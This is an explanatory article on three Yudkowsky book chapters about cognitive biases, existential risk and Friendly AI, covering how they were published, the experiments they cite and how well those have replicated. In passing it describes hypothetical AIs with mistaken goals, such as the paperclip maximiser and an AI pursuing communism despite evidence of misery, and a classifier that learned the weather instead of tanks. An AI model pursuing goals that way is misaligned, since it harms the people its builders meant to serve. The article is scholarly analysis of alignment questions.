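# Singularity Institute chapters in academic books: Global Catastrophic Risks (2008) and The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence (2014)

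## The three chapters, the two books and the ideas they assume

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who in 2000 founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a US nonprofit. University presses published three book chapters that he wrote or co-wrote between 2008 and 2014. Two are in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection on the gravest dangers to humanity that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. The third, which Yudkowsky wrote with Bostrom, is in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a survey of the field from Cambridge University Press. Most of the ideas in the chapters had already circulated for years, largely outside academic publishing. The chapters therefore show how these speculative arguments got into scholarly print, and their later history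 gives some indication of how scholars responded.

| Chapter | Book | Pages | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks" | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, chapter 5 | 91–119 | Yudkowsky |
| "Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk" | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, chapter 15 | 308–345 | Yudkowsky |
| "The ethics of artificial intelligence" | *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, chapter 15 | 316–334 | Bostrom and Yudkowsky |

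The biases chapter is in the 2008 book's opening part on background and method, next to chapters on insurance and systems engineering. The AI chapter comes much later, among the "risks from unintended consequences", between a chapter on pandemics and one mainly about particle accelerators. Twenty-four people wrote the 21 chapters that follow the introduction, and Yudkowsky is the only one with two. The ethics chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2014), closes the Cambridge handbook. Its reference list includes both 2008 chapters, with the AI chapter recommended as further reading.

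Yudkowsky is the only Singularity Institute author on the three chapters. Bostrom, at Oxford, edited the 2008 volume with Ćirković, at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. Keith Frankish of the Open University in Milton Keynes and William Ramsey of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, edited the Cambridge handbook, and the ethics chapter's only link to Oxford is Bostrom as co-author. So Bostrom could accept or refuse Yudkowsky's work in 2008, while other editors judged their joint chapter in 2014. The handbook is therefore better evidence that outsiders thought the work worth publishing, though having an Oxford philosopher as first author probably helped.

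### The two institutes

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to build safe advanced AI. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on AI as a threat to human survival, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) report that the Institute later stopped trying to create or hasten such systems and turned to the safety problems they would bring, though they cannot say exactly when. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from machines that improve themselves. The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, or in 2012 according to Burden and colleagues, so Yudkowsky's affiliation in the 2014 chapter differs from the one on the 2006 drafts.

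Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough describes its mission as studying humanity's big-picture questions, including its worst dangers. FHI was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, but relations between them soured. According to FHI's closing statement, the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

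### From conception to print

Work on the 2008 book began slightly before FHI was founded. Bostrom and Ćirković trace the project to Ćirković's visit to Oxford in 2004. On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) sent drafts of both chapters to eight mailing lists, several of them for transhumanists (people who favour using technology to extend human abilities). In the email, headed *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky asked readers to report any "gross mistakes" while there was still time to submit changes, and advised anyone reading both to begin with the biases chapter.

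At that point the AI chapter was titled "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk". Later drafts of the two chapters, Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) and *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), are both dated 31 August 2006, and by then the AI chapter had its final title.

Publication took nearly two more years. The Oxford Martin School's page for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) dates the book to 3 July 2008, and the Future of Humanity Institute's page lists a 576-page hardback at £25. The paperback followed in 2011, according to Wikipedia's *Global Catastrophic Risks (book)*. FHI also held a conference under the book's title, where Yudkowsky gave two talks on much the same subjects as the chapters. In one of the abstracts in *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, Yudkowsky suggests that people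 overlook intelligence as a force for good and ill because it is hard to analyse.

The ethics chapter took longer to appear. The header of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's draft, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), gives that year as the handbook's expected publication date. The hardback appeared in June 2014, on the 12th according to the bookseller Akademika (2014), and Cambridge put the text online in July. Someone updated at least the references in between, since the published list includes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. But the draft predates the surge in machine learning that Burden and colleagues date to 2012, when faster hardware let researchers train much larger neural networks, so the chapter's comments on the technology of its day are best read with 2011 in mind.

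### What publication in an edited volume involves

An edited volume is a book of chapters by different authors, and it is put together differently from a journal issue. Journal authors normally submit a finished article without an invitation. The editor sends it to two or more specialists, usually anonymous, who judge that article alone and advise whether to reject it, ask for changes or accept it. At a selective journal, most submissions are rejected.

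The editors of an edited volume usually choose the subject, decide which topics need a chapter and invite people to write them. The press then decides whether to publish the book as a whole, typically after outside readers have commented on a proposal and sometimes on a full manuscript. Scrutiny of individual chapters varies greatly from book to book. An invited author may get detailed criticism or almost none, and editors seldom turn down a chapter they have asked for. Bostrom and Ćirković fit this pattern, since they say they asked their contributors to assess risks as they stand and as they might develop. They also admit that contingencies beyond their control shaped the contents, and they thank one outside reader for going through the entire draft. The Cambridge handbook consists of "original essays", meaning essays written for the book.

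Edited books suit material of this kind. In 2006, few specialist journals would have been an obvious place for a survey of psychological findings with applications to human extinction, and fewer still for a chapter of nearly 40 pages on a technology that did not exist. Readers can infer less from the imprint, though. An Oxford or Cambridge title page shows that the editors wanted the chapter and that the press accepted the book, but not whether specialists in AI had tested the argument.

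### The basic terms

Bostrom and Ćirković use *global catastrophic risk* loosely, for a risk that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They count a disaster that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, even if some region of the world escapes it, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake. They leave the cases in between vague. In a review of the book, Baum (2009) simplifies this to a threshold of roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars, which is a serviceable shorthand, although the editors chose not to set an exact threshold. Global catastrophes in this sense have happened before, and the editors' examples include the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars.

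The term *existential risk* is much narrower. It covers only risks that threaten to extinguish intelligent life that began on Earth, or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically compared with what would otherwise have been possible. A worldwide tyranny that never ended could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. The editors classify risks by scope (how many people a disaster affects) and intensity (how badly it affects them). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and the Spanish flu was global and endurable. Existential risks are at the extreme of both dimensions, because the harm is terminal and reaches every generation that could have come afterwards.

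The distinction matters for the AI chapter because people ordinarily learn to manage dangers by suffering them on a small scale first. Nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so the editors conclude that precautions have to come before the first one. How much worse it would be than a catastrophe with survivors depends heavily on how much weight one gives to the lives of people who might exist in future, which the editors acknowledge is controversial. They note that on many ethical theories that add up well-being across everyone, maximising expected value amounts in practice to minimising existential risk. A reader who gives possible people little or no weight has much less reason to treat extinction as a separate category.

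Burden and colleagues quote Bostrom's definition of a *superintelligence* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of, but it does require breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, falls far short because it could not even play checkers, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe.

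In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the name *intelligence explosion* to one route by which superintelligence might arrive. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then do the same. This is a hypothesis about speed and sequence, so somebody could reject it and still believe that machines will overtake people in every field, perhaps after a century of ordinary engineering. The hypothesis matters in practice because a fast explosion would leave little time to correct a mistake in the first machine's goals.

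*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) introduced the remaining term, *Friendly AI*, for AI that benefits people and does not harm them once it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world. "Friendly" describes the AI's outward behaviour and does not imply that engineers should copy the human instinct for friendship into a machine. Yudkowsky required that no solution depend on the AI staying weak or believing something false, since such a safeguard would fail once the AI had improved enough. Friendly AI in the full sense therefore has goals that are good for humans and stay so while the AI rewrites itself.

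### Where the arguments had appeared before

Good published the idea in *Advances in Computers*, a series of edited volumes from Academic Press. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took it up in a March 1993 symposium paper. He called it the "technological singularity" and raised the possibility that the human race might not survive. These ideas had some readers but little standing. Burden and colleagues recall that the cosmologist Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century*, put Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". Rees later wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

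Bostrom set out the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, an online journal with transhumanist roots. His "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003) includes the now familiar thought experiment in which a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips uses the Earth and everyone on it for that purpose.

The Singularity Institute itself published two earlier works by Yudkowsky. *Creating Friendly AI* (June 2001) was close to the length of a book and had its own glossary. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) was an essay on what a Friendly AI ought to be for. In it, Yudkowsky distinguished what people ask for from what they want. If a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A does what he said but doesn't give him what he wanted. Yudkowsky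 proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agreed. He also warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces, an example repeated in the 2008 AI chapter.

Yudkowsky has since called most of his pre-2002 work obsolete, and the AI chapter was partly a replacement for it. In the June 2006 email, he presented the draft as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked that links to *Creating Friendly AI* point to the chapter instead.

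## The 2008 chapter on cognitive biases

Psychologists call an error of judgment a *bias* when people make it predictably and in the same direction. Many biases come from *heuristics*, mental shortcuts that usually give a good answer quickly but sometimes mislead. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky reviews experiments on ten effects of this general kind and applies them to disasters that could kill everyone. He starts from the premise that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if it happens, it will probably be by mistake. The chapter also works as a general introduction to the field, and one blogger, in *Heuristics and Biases* (2007), thought the draft was the best introduction available.

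Yudkowsky begins with Substance P, an imaginary explosive that could wreck the planet if set off by a strong enough radio signal. The world's leading expert puts the threshold at about 4,000 terawatts, is 98% confident that it lies between 500 and 80,000 terawatts, and says that 10 terawatts could not possibly set off the explosive. The sections on anchoring and overconfidence give reasons to distrust this answer, even though it sounds careful and a major US study of nuclear reactor safety collected expert opinion in the same way in 1975.

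### Rare events and detailed stories

*Availability* is the ease with which examples come to mind. People use it to judge how common things are, which is why most of them guess that more English words start with R than have R as their third letter, when the reverse is true. In 1978 Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. The respondents knew roughly which causes were most common, but they greatly overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many, and they ranked homicide above diabetes. Combs and Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. The errors closely matched the papers' selective coverage, with correlations of .85 and .89 (1 is a perfect match).

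Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has witnessed one. (Ćirković pointed out one near miss, the Toba supereruption of about 73,000 BCE, but it happened long before writing.) The experiment gives this inference little support. A correlation can't show that newspapers caused the errors, since editors and readers may find the same deaths interesting. The results could also suggest the opposite bias, since people overestimated rare causes of death that made the news, and extinction is a rare event that films and novels often depict.

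Kates found that people on flood plains didn't think they needed to worry about floods worse than the worst recent one. Burton and colleagues reported that dams and levees made floods less frequent, but that people behind them took fewer precautions and average yearly damage went up.

*Hindsight bias* makes past events look more predictable than they were. Kamin and Rachlinski tested it with a case about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also learned that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. Explicitly warning people about hindsight barely changed this figure (56%). The bias also makes disasters look easier to prevent than they were. NASA could have saved the space shuttle *Challenger* only by acting on every warning sign that looked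 as serious as the faulty seals, without knowing which one mattered.

Yudkowsky takes the idea of *black swans* from the writer Nassim Taleb. These are rare events so large that they outweigh everything that happens in ordinary years. An investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 otherwise looks reliably profitable, but loses $10.20 on average. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because people learn how to prevent the last disaster rather than learning to expect surprises. For example, the US banned box-cutters on planes after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

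The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake of rating a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 88 undergraduates to rank eight statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first statement cannot be more probable than the second. In general, p(A and B) ≤ p(A).

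Some students might have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". A second experiment avoided that problem by using a die with four green faces and two red ones. The researchers offered 125 students $25 if the sequence they chose turned up in 20 rolls. Sixty-five percent chose GRGRRR over RGRRR, even though the shorter sequence is contained in the longer one and so turns up whenever the longer one does. Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. One group gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations than another group gave to the break alone.

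Yudkowsky concludes that adding detail to a forecast makes it more convincing but less likely to be true. This applies to reassuring forecasts as much as to alarming ones. If humanity is safe only because A, B, C, D and E all hold, the failure of any one of them could put it at risk. The inference is valid, and because it depends mainly on probability theory, it would hold even if the Linda experiments, which the critic Richard Loosemore attacked in 2006, had another explanation.

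Yudkowsky also argues that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, at least one will happen 52% of the time. Extinction could come from any of several causes, so people may put the total risk too low. But this bias doesn't show how large the total is, and seven risks of one in a million still add up to very little. The conjunction fallacy is also a reason to doubt specific predictions of AI disaster, which need several things to be true together. Yudkowsky concedes something similar about one of his old forecasts, which he now calls "complete gibberish". It gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018.

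### First answers and first impressions

In an experiment on *confirmation bias*, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a secret rule and let them test other triplets. Someone who suspected "numbers increasing by two" would try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and announce the wrong answer. The rule was any three ascending numbers, and only 21% found it. The bias is stronger where people care about the answer. Taber and Lodge had students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and found that the politically knowledgeable were more prone to it because they could think of more counterarguments to views they disliked.

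Yudkowsky applies this to scientists who declare a catastrophe impossible. Readers have to trust that these scientists checked unwelcome equations no harder than welcome ones. He sees no good institutional fix, because if merely suggesting an existential risk were enough to stop a project, scientists would stop suggesting such risks.

*Anchoring* is the pull of an initial number on a later estimate. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 15 or 65, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 15 and 45% for people who saw 65. The expert on Substance P makes a related mistake, starting from a best guess and adjusting too little in each direction, which makes the range too narrow. Other kinds of irrelevant information have similar effects. A sign reading "Limit 12 per customer"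 led supermarket shoppers to buy more soup.

Yudkowsky extends the point to fiction. Reporters who mention the *Terminator* films when writing about AI know the films are invented but treat them rather like a precedent, which he calls generalization from fictional evidence. The idea is plausible, but he cites no experiment on films. He argues only that if a random number can shift an estimate, a whole film should shift it more.

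People use the *affect heuristic* when they judge particular facts by a general good or bad feeling. On a scale from 0 to 20, people's support averaged 10.4 for airport equipment that would save 150 lives and 13.6 for equipment that would save 98% of 150 lives, presumably because 98% sounds close to perfect. Finucane and colleagues found that people who learned of greater risks from a technology also lowered their estimate of its benefits, although the information had no bearing on benefits. Yudkowsky describes the same effect in himself. He had expected more from AI than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it until closer study convinced him that the most powerful technologies also had the most difficult risks.

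### Large numbers, extreme odds and other people

*Scope neglect* is a failure to respond to the size of a problem. Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Studies of risks to human life found something similar. When Carson and Mitchell raised the stated death rate from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600, people offered only about four times as much to reduce it. The most widely accepted explanation is that respondents picture a single oil-soaked bird and put a price on how the picture makes them feel.

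Yudkowsky infers that people are not ten times as determined to prevent 100 million deaths as to prevent 10 million. This is well supported as a claim about feeling and willingness to pay. It is less well supported as a claim about what people value, because respondents may have a fixed sum in mind for good causes, which Yudkowsky acknowledges as a possible explanation. A question about birds also can't measure how people respond to the loss of all future generations.

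The evidence on overconfidence comes from tests of *calibration*, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Alpert and Raiffa asked subjects for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer to factual questions, such as total US egg production. In a well-calibrated group, about 20 of the 1,000 answers would have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. A second group got feedback and a long explanation of the problem, which cut the share of answers outside their ranges from 34% to 19%, still far more than 2%. Seven well-known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, with ranges meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges contained it.

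Substance P's expert was 99% confident that the threshold was above 500 terawatts, but these results are a good reason not to rely on that estimate. Yudkowsky goes further and thinks that when an expert puts a risk at a million to one without actuarial data or a well-confirmed model, the odds are probably more like 20 to 1, although he says this is not an exact conversion. The 20 to 1 figure is best read as the chance that the expert is wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the expert's reasoning is faulty and that, if it is, the disaster has a probability of one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000, which is 50 times the expert's figure but still far below one in 20. Poor calibration also counts against people who confidently predict catastrophe.

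The last effect, *bystander apathy*, comes from social psychology. Latané and Darley let smoke into a room under a door. Of subjects who were alone, 75% reported it, but only 10% did when two of the experimenters' confederates sat there and ignored it. People look to each other for signs of an emergency while trying to appear calm, so each sees the others doing nothing. Yudkowsky offers this as one reason so few people work on existential risks. It could well be part of the explanation, but it isn't evidence that a given risk is real, since people also ignore harmless things.

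### Two claims of Yudkowsky's own

Most of the chapter reports other people's research, but near the end Yudkowsky proposes that human extinction triggers a different way of thinking, which he calls a "separate magisterium". He says that people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. They would be outraged by a plan to destroy Paris and horrified by a child's cancer, yet they calmly discuss human extinction, which would kill everyone in Paris and the child as well. His explanation is that people respond to descriptions of events, and "the end of the world" is a phrase from myth and cinema. He admits that his evidence is only anecdotal and says that researchers had not yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk, but should.

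The other claim, in a section headed "A final caution", is that knowledge of biases can make people worse at reasoning. So many errors are known that any unwelcome idea will resemble one of them, and a clever reader can always find a reason to dismiss it. Yudkowsky recommends showing that opponents have their facts wrong before diagnosing their psychology, which hardly matters if they have made no factual errors. He put confirmation bias before overconfidence in the chapter so that readers would already have this warning when they learned how often experts are wrong.

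The caution is sound, and it applies to the chapter itself. Yudkowsky lists about ten psychological reasons why people might ignore existential risks and spends much less time on why they might exaggerate them. A sceptic could use the same experiments to write a chapter about people who worry too much, with vivid films, detailed scenarios and overconfident forecasters as the main evidence, but neither chapter would show how large any risk is.

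### Preparing readers for the AI chapter

Yudkowsky wrote the chapter partly to prepare readers for his chapter on AI. In the August 2006 draft of the AI chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) repeats the June email's advice to read the biases chapter first, and the printed version keeps it. His reason is that many biases get worse when information is sparse, and AI is the hardest of the book's risks to analyse. Unlike asteroid strikes, AI has no accident statistics, and there is no precise physical model of it.

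Both chapters also rest on the premise that catastrophe is most likely to come from a mistake. If so, the most dangerous AI developers are those who sincerely but wrongly believe that their system will be friendly. The biases chapter explains how intelligent people could come to believe this, but Yudkowsky needs his separate arguments about AI to show that they would be wrong.

### Later replications and experiments on extinction

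In the same draft, Yudkowsky contrasts AI with cognitive biases, which he calls "settled science". He wrote this before psychology's replication crisis, when researchers often failed to reproduce published results. According to *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, a post about a passage cut from a 2018 draft on AI safety, many bias experiments had failed to reproduce by then, and its author deliberately chose ones that had held up.

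So "settled" was too strong for the field as a whole, though some effects have held up better than others. Anchoring replicated very well in the 2014 Many Labs project, which repeated well-known experiments with 36 groups of participants. The soup experiment deserves more caution, because Cornell University found in 2018 that its lead author, Brian Wansink, had committed academic misconduct in his research. Scope neglect has been hard to correct. In 2023, Maier and colleagues tried to make people's donations reflect the size of the problem, and called the attempt an "unsuccessful quest" in their title.

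Researchers have also begun to run the experiments on extinction that Yudkowsky asked for. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78% of a US sample thought human extinction would be bad. They also asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Among those who ranked the outcomes in that order, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the US thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from nothing to 80%.

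This answer need not reflect scope neglect, since counting deaths gives the same answer (80% is four times 20%). Most participants left out the future. When the researchers reminded people that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, the British figure rose to 50%, and when they described that future as wonderful, it reached 77%. The results are also evidence against the separate magisterium as a general account. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims' suffering and death, whereas Yudkowsky had thought that deaths stop seeming bad in this context.

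Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, report five newer studies from the US and China. Between 66% and 70% of participants called extinction within a century bad, 7% to 9% called it good, and the rest said neither. So a minority held the detached attitude that Yudkowsky described, and some of them may hold it for considered moral reasons. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% in the US and 15% in China. Specialists in a separate survey estimated 6%, so there is no sign here of the underestimation that Yudkowsky expected the availability heuristic to cause.

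People's priorities were less consistent. Asked about extinction on its own, 63% of one US sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. Another US sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Coleman and colleagues then tested whether considering a smaller disaster first would help people grasp the scale of extinction. They asked some participants how probable the death of a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then asked the same about all of humanity. The comparison lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no significant effect on how people weighed extinction against healthcare and other issues. A short course in multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't change their priorities either. Yudkowsky's suspicion that such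 judgments don't follow this arithmetic looks right, but the studies can't show that extinction is a special case because they didn't compare it with other catastrophes.

Even the estimates of 5% and 15% may depend heavily on how the question was asked. The organisers of a forecasting tournament on existential risk surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction by 2100 was also 5% when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample gave their answer as a "1-in-X" chance after seeing examples such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and the median fell to 1 in 15 million. The examples may have acted as anchors, so it is unclear which answer is closer to what people believe, if they have a stable belief.

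Specialists have firmer views. In the tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had them spend four months exchanging arguments with superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither side materially changed the other's mind, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Disconfirmation bias, the habit of examining unwelcome evidence more harshly, would produce that result, but so would an honest disagreement about events decades away, on which four months of discussion could supply little new evidence.

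## The 2008 chapter on what an AI would want

Yudkowsky's case that sincere AI developers could be badly wrong starts with *anthropomorphism*, the habit of expecting human traits in things that are not human. This error is not among the ten in the biases chapter. He thinks it leads both optimists and pessimists to believe they know what an AI would want when all they know is that it is intelligent. The argument is spread over about ten pages of the AI chapter and can be reduced to four premises and a conclusion.

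| | Claim | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People predict other minds by imagining themselves in their place. | 309–310 |
| 2 | This works between humans because complex adaptations are universal within a species, so all humans share one basic design. | 309 |
| 3 | Possible minds vary far more than human minds do. | 311 |
| 4 | Intelligence gives an AI the ability to do things, but not a motive for doing them. | 314–315 |
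| Conclusion | Nobody can read an AI's goals off from its intelligence, so its builders have to design them. | 311–317 |

### Imagining oneself in another mind's place

Until recently, the only powerful intelligences people had to deal with were other people. Yudkowsky argues that people therefore evolved to predict others by imagining themselves in their place, and that they still do this where it doesn't work. On page 310 he recalls old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. A creature with a separate evolutionary history would have no reason to find her attractive. The artist probably never thought about the alien's mind, and treated her attractiveness as a fact that any creature would notice.

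His experimental evidence comes from *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996), in which Barrett and Keil mainly studied ideas of God. They played students short recorded stories and then asked whether particular details had been in them. In one story, God is answering a prayer in another part of the world when a boy trapped in a river starts to pray, and God soon frees him by moving a rock. One detail in the test was that God had just finished answering the other prayer, which the story leaves open. The students were right about details of this kind only 38.8% of the time, although 94.4% of those who filled in a questionnaire agreed that God can do several mental things at once.

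Another 15 students heard the stories with "Uncomp" in place of God. Uncomp is a supercomputer of the year 4093, made of microscopic sensors and effectors that cover the whole Earth. It has no central processor, never moves and does many things at once. All but one of the students answered every question correctly in a quiz about this description. Yet they were right on only 49.1% of the questions that tested whether they had imagined Uncomp with human-like limits, compared with 81.5% of those about the facts of the stories. Yudkowsky concludes that people picture an AI as human-like even when they consciously believe that it isn't.

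The experiment supports Yudkowsky less than this suggests. The correct answer to every question about human-like limits was "no", so a student who guessed would have scored about 50%, almost exactly what the Uncomp group scored. The questions also asked where the computer was, what it could sense and how many things it could attend to, but not about its goals, which are the subject of the rest of his argument.

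He also leaves out a second study in the same paper. In that study, students had printed stories in front of them about invented beings called Mog, Beebo and Swek, and could look back at a description of each being's powers. Their accuracy on the human-like details was 92.5% of their accuracy on plain facts, compared with 62.2% for God in the printed stories and 59.9% for Uncomp in the recorded ones. So people can largely avoid the mistake if they have the facts available and time to check them.

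The stories themselves may have caused some of the errors. Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*, points out that in the river story God helps the boy "though" he was busy far away. The word makes sense only if distance and other work would normally hinder God, and a competent reader will infer that they do. The general tendency still looks real, at least for gods. In a review of the research, Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2016) found that adults distinguish supernatural minds from human ones when asked directly, but much less so in their implicit responses. It is reasonable to guess that people also project human motives onto AI, but the Uncomp study is weak evidence for this.

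### One human design and many others

The second premise rests on a calculation about evolution. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population has each gene, independently of the others. The chance that an organism has all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Nearly all carriers of any one gene would get no benefit from it, so natural selection would hardly favour it. Even if 90% of the population had each gene, only about 35% would have all ten.

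Complex machinery therefore has to evolve in stages. A gene that is useful by itself spreads through almost the whole species. A second gene that depends on the first becomes reliably useful only after that, and then it spreads too. So every member of the species ends up with the same machinery, with differences of degree. Yudkowsky writes that one robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. He applies this to minds, citing research that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions.

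This is a good reason to expect humans to share a design, but it doesn't show how much of what people want is part of that design. People with the same six emotions have pursued goals as different as founding monasteries and founding empires.

AI programs share no common ancestry with humans or with each other. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a map of *mind design space*, the set of all possible minds. All humans fit into a tiny circle, inside a slightly larger one that holds all biological life, and the rest of the map contains nothing familiar. He remarks that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. People and petunias do share some basic biology, since the molecular machinery that makes ATP, the chemical that powers cells, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria.

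### Goals as targets

Yudkowsky uses the term "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for the assumption that an AI will do something because it can. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but the future will be full of such cheesecakes only if the superintelligence wants them. On page 315 he finds the same assumption in a pessimist's argument that nobody should build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, and in an optimist's argument that somebody should build one because it could save millions of lives.

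The word "wanting" suggests human psychology, so he introduces a more general idea. An *optimization process* is a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Almost every arrangement of a Toyota Corolla's atoms would be useless as transport, and the car exists because its designers steered towards one of the rare arrangements that work. Natural selection is also an optimization process, although it has no mind. The idea is useful because the target can be easier to predict than the steps. A passenger whose friend is driving to the airport in an unfamiliar city can predict that they will arrive there without being able to predict any of the turns.

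The definition leaves out human feelings, but it does not specify the target. The passenger knows where the car is going because the friend offered a lift to the airport. Someone dealing with an unfamiliar AI would have to infer its target from its design or past behaviour.

Yudkowsky argues that AI developers need one design that they have solid grounds for expecting to do good, rather than a theory of what AIs in general would want. He draws an analogy with computer chips. A theorem of computer science shows that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it performs a given task, even multiplication. Engineers still make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can promise that a particular bridge will carry 30 tons without having a theory of every possible structure.

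People often told Yudkowsky that trying to build a Friendly AI was hopeless, because a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He replies on page 317 that this repeats the cheesecake mistake of assuming that an AI will do something because it can. He could take a pill that would make him enjoy murder, but he wouldn't, because he doesn't want people to die (the 2014 chapter makes the point with Gandhi). An AI might still change its goals by accident, so he suggests, without developing the idea, that it could check each change with a formal proof, as engineers do for chips with 155 million transistors. He also points out that anyone who calls Friendly AI impossible is making a claim about every possible mind, including those of kind people.

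### Two ways to fail

Yudkowsky divides failed attempts at Friendly AI into two overlapping kinds. In a *philosophical failure*, the AI pursues the goal its builders intended, but that goal was a mistake. In a *technical failure*, the AI doesn't work as its builders think it does.

His example of philosophical failure is an AI whose programmers make it bring about communism, though he says libertarianism or any other favourite system would also work as an example. He writes on page 319 that the first communists were mostly idealists who expected workers to have shorter hours and better lives. They valued such lives and believed, as a matter of fact, that communism would produce them. An AI given only the value could abandon communism if the evidence turned against it. But if communism itself were the goal, the AI could learn that the system made people miserable and continue anyway, because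 its goal doesn't refer to misery.

Yudkowsky calls this programming means instead of ends. He suggests that an AI built before Copernicus could still have discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, provided its programmers understood inference better than astronomy. The remedy works for mistaken facts but not for mistaken values. Someone who replaces "communism" with "happiness" still has to decide what counts as happiness, and more evidence about the world may not correct a bad answer.

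As an example of technical failure, he retells a famous story on page 321. US Army researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, on half of each set. It then sorted the other 100 photographs perfectly, so it could not have just memorised the first 100. But in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

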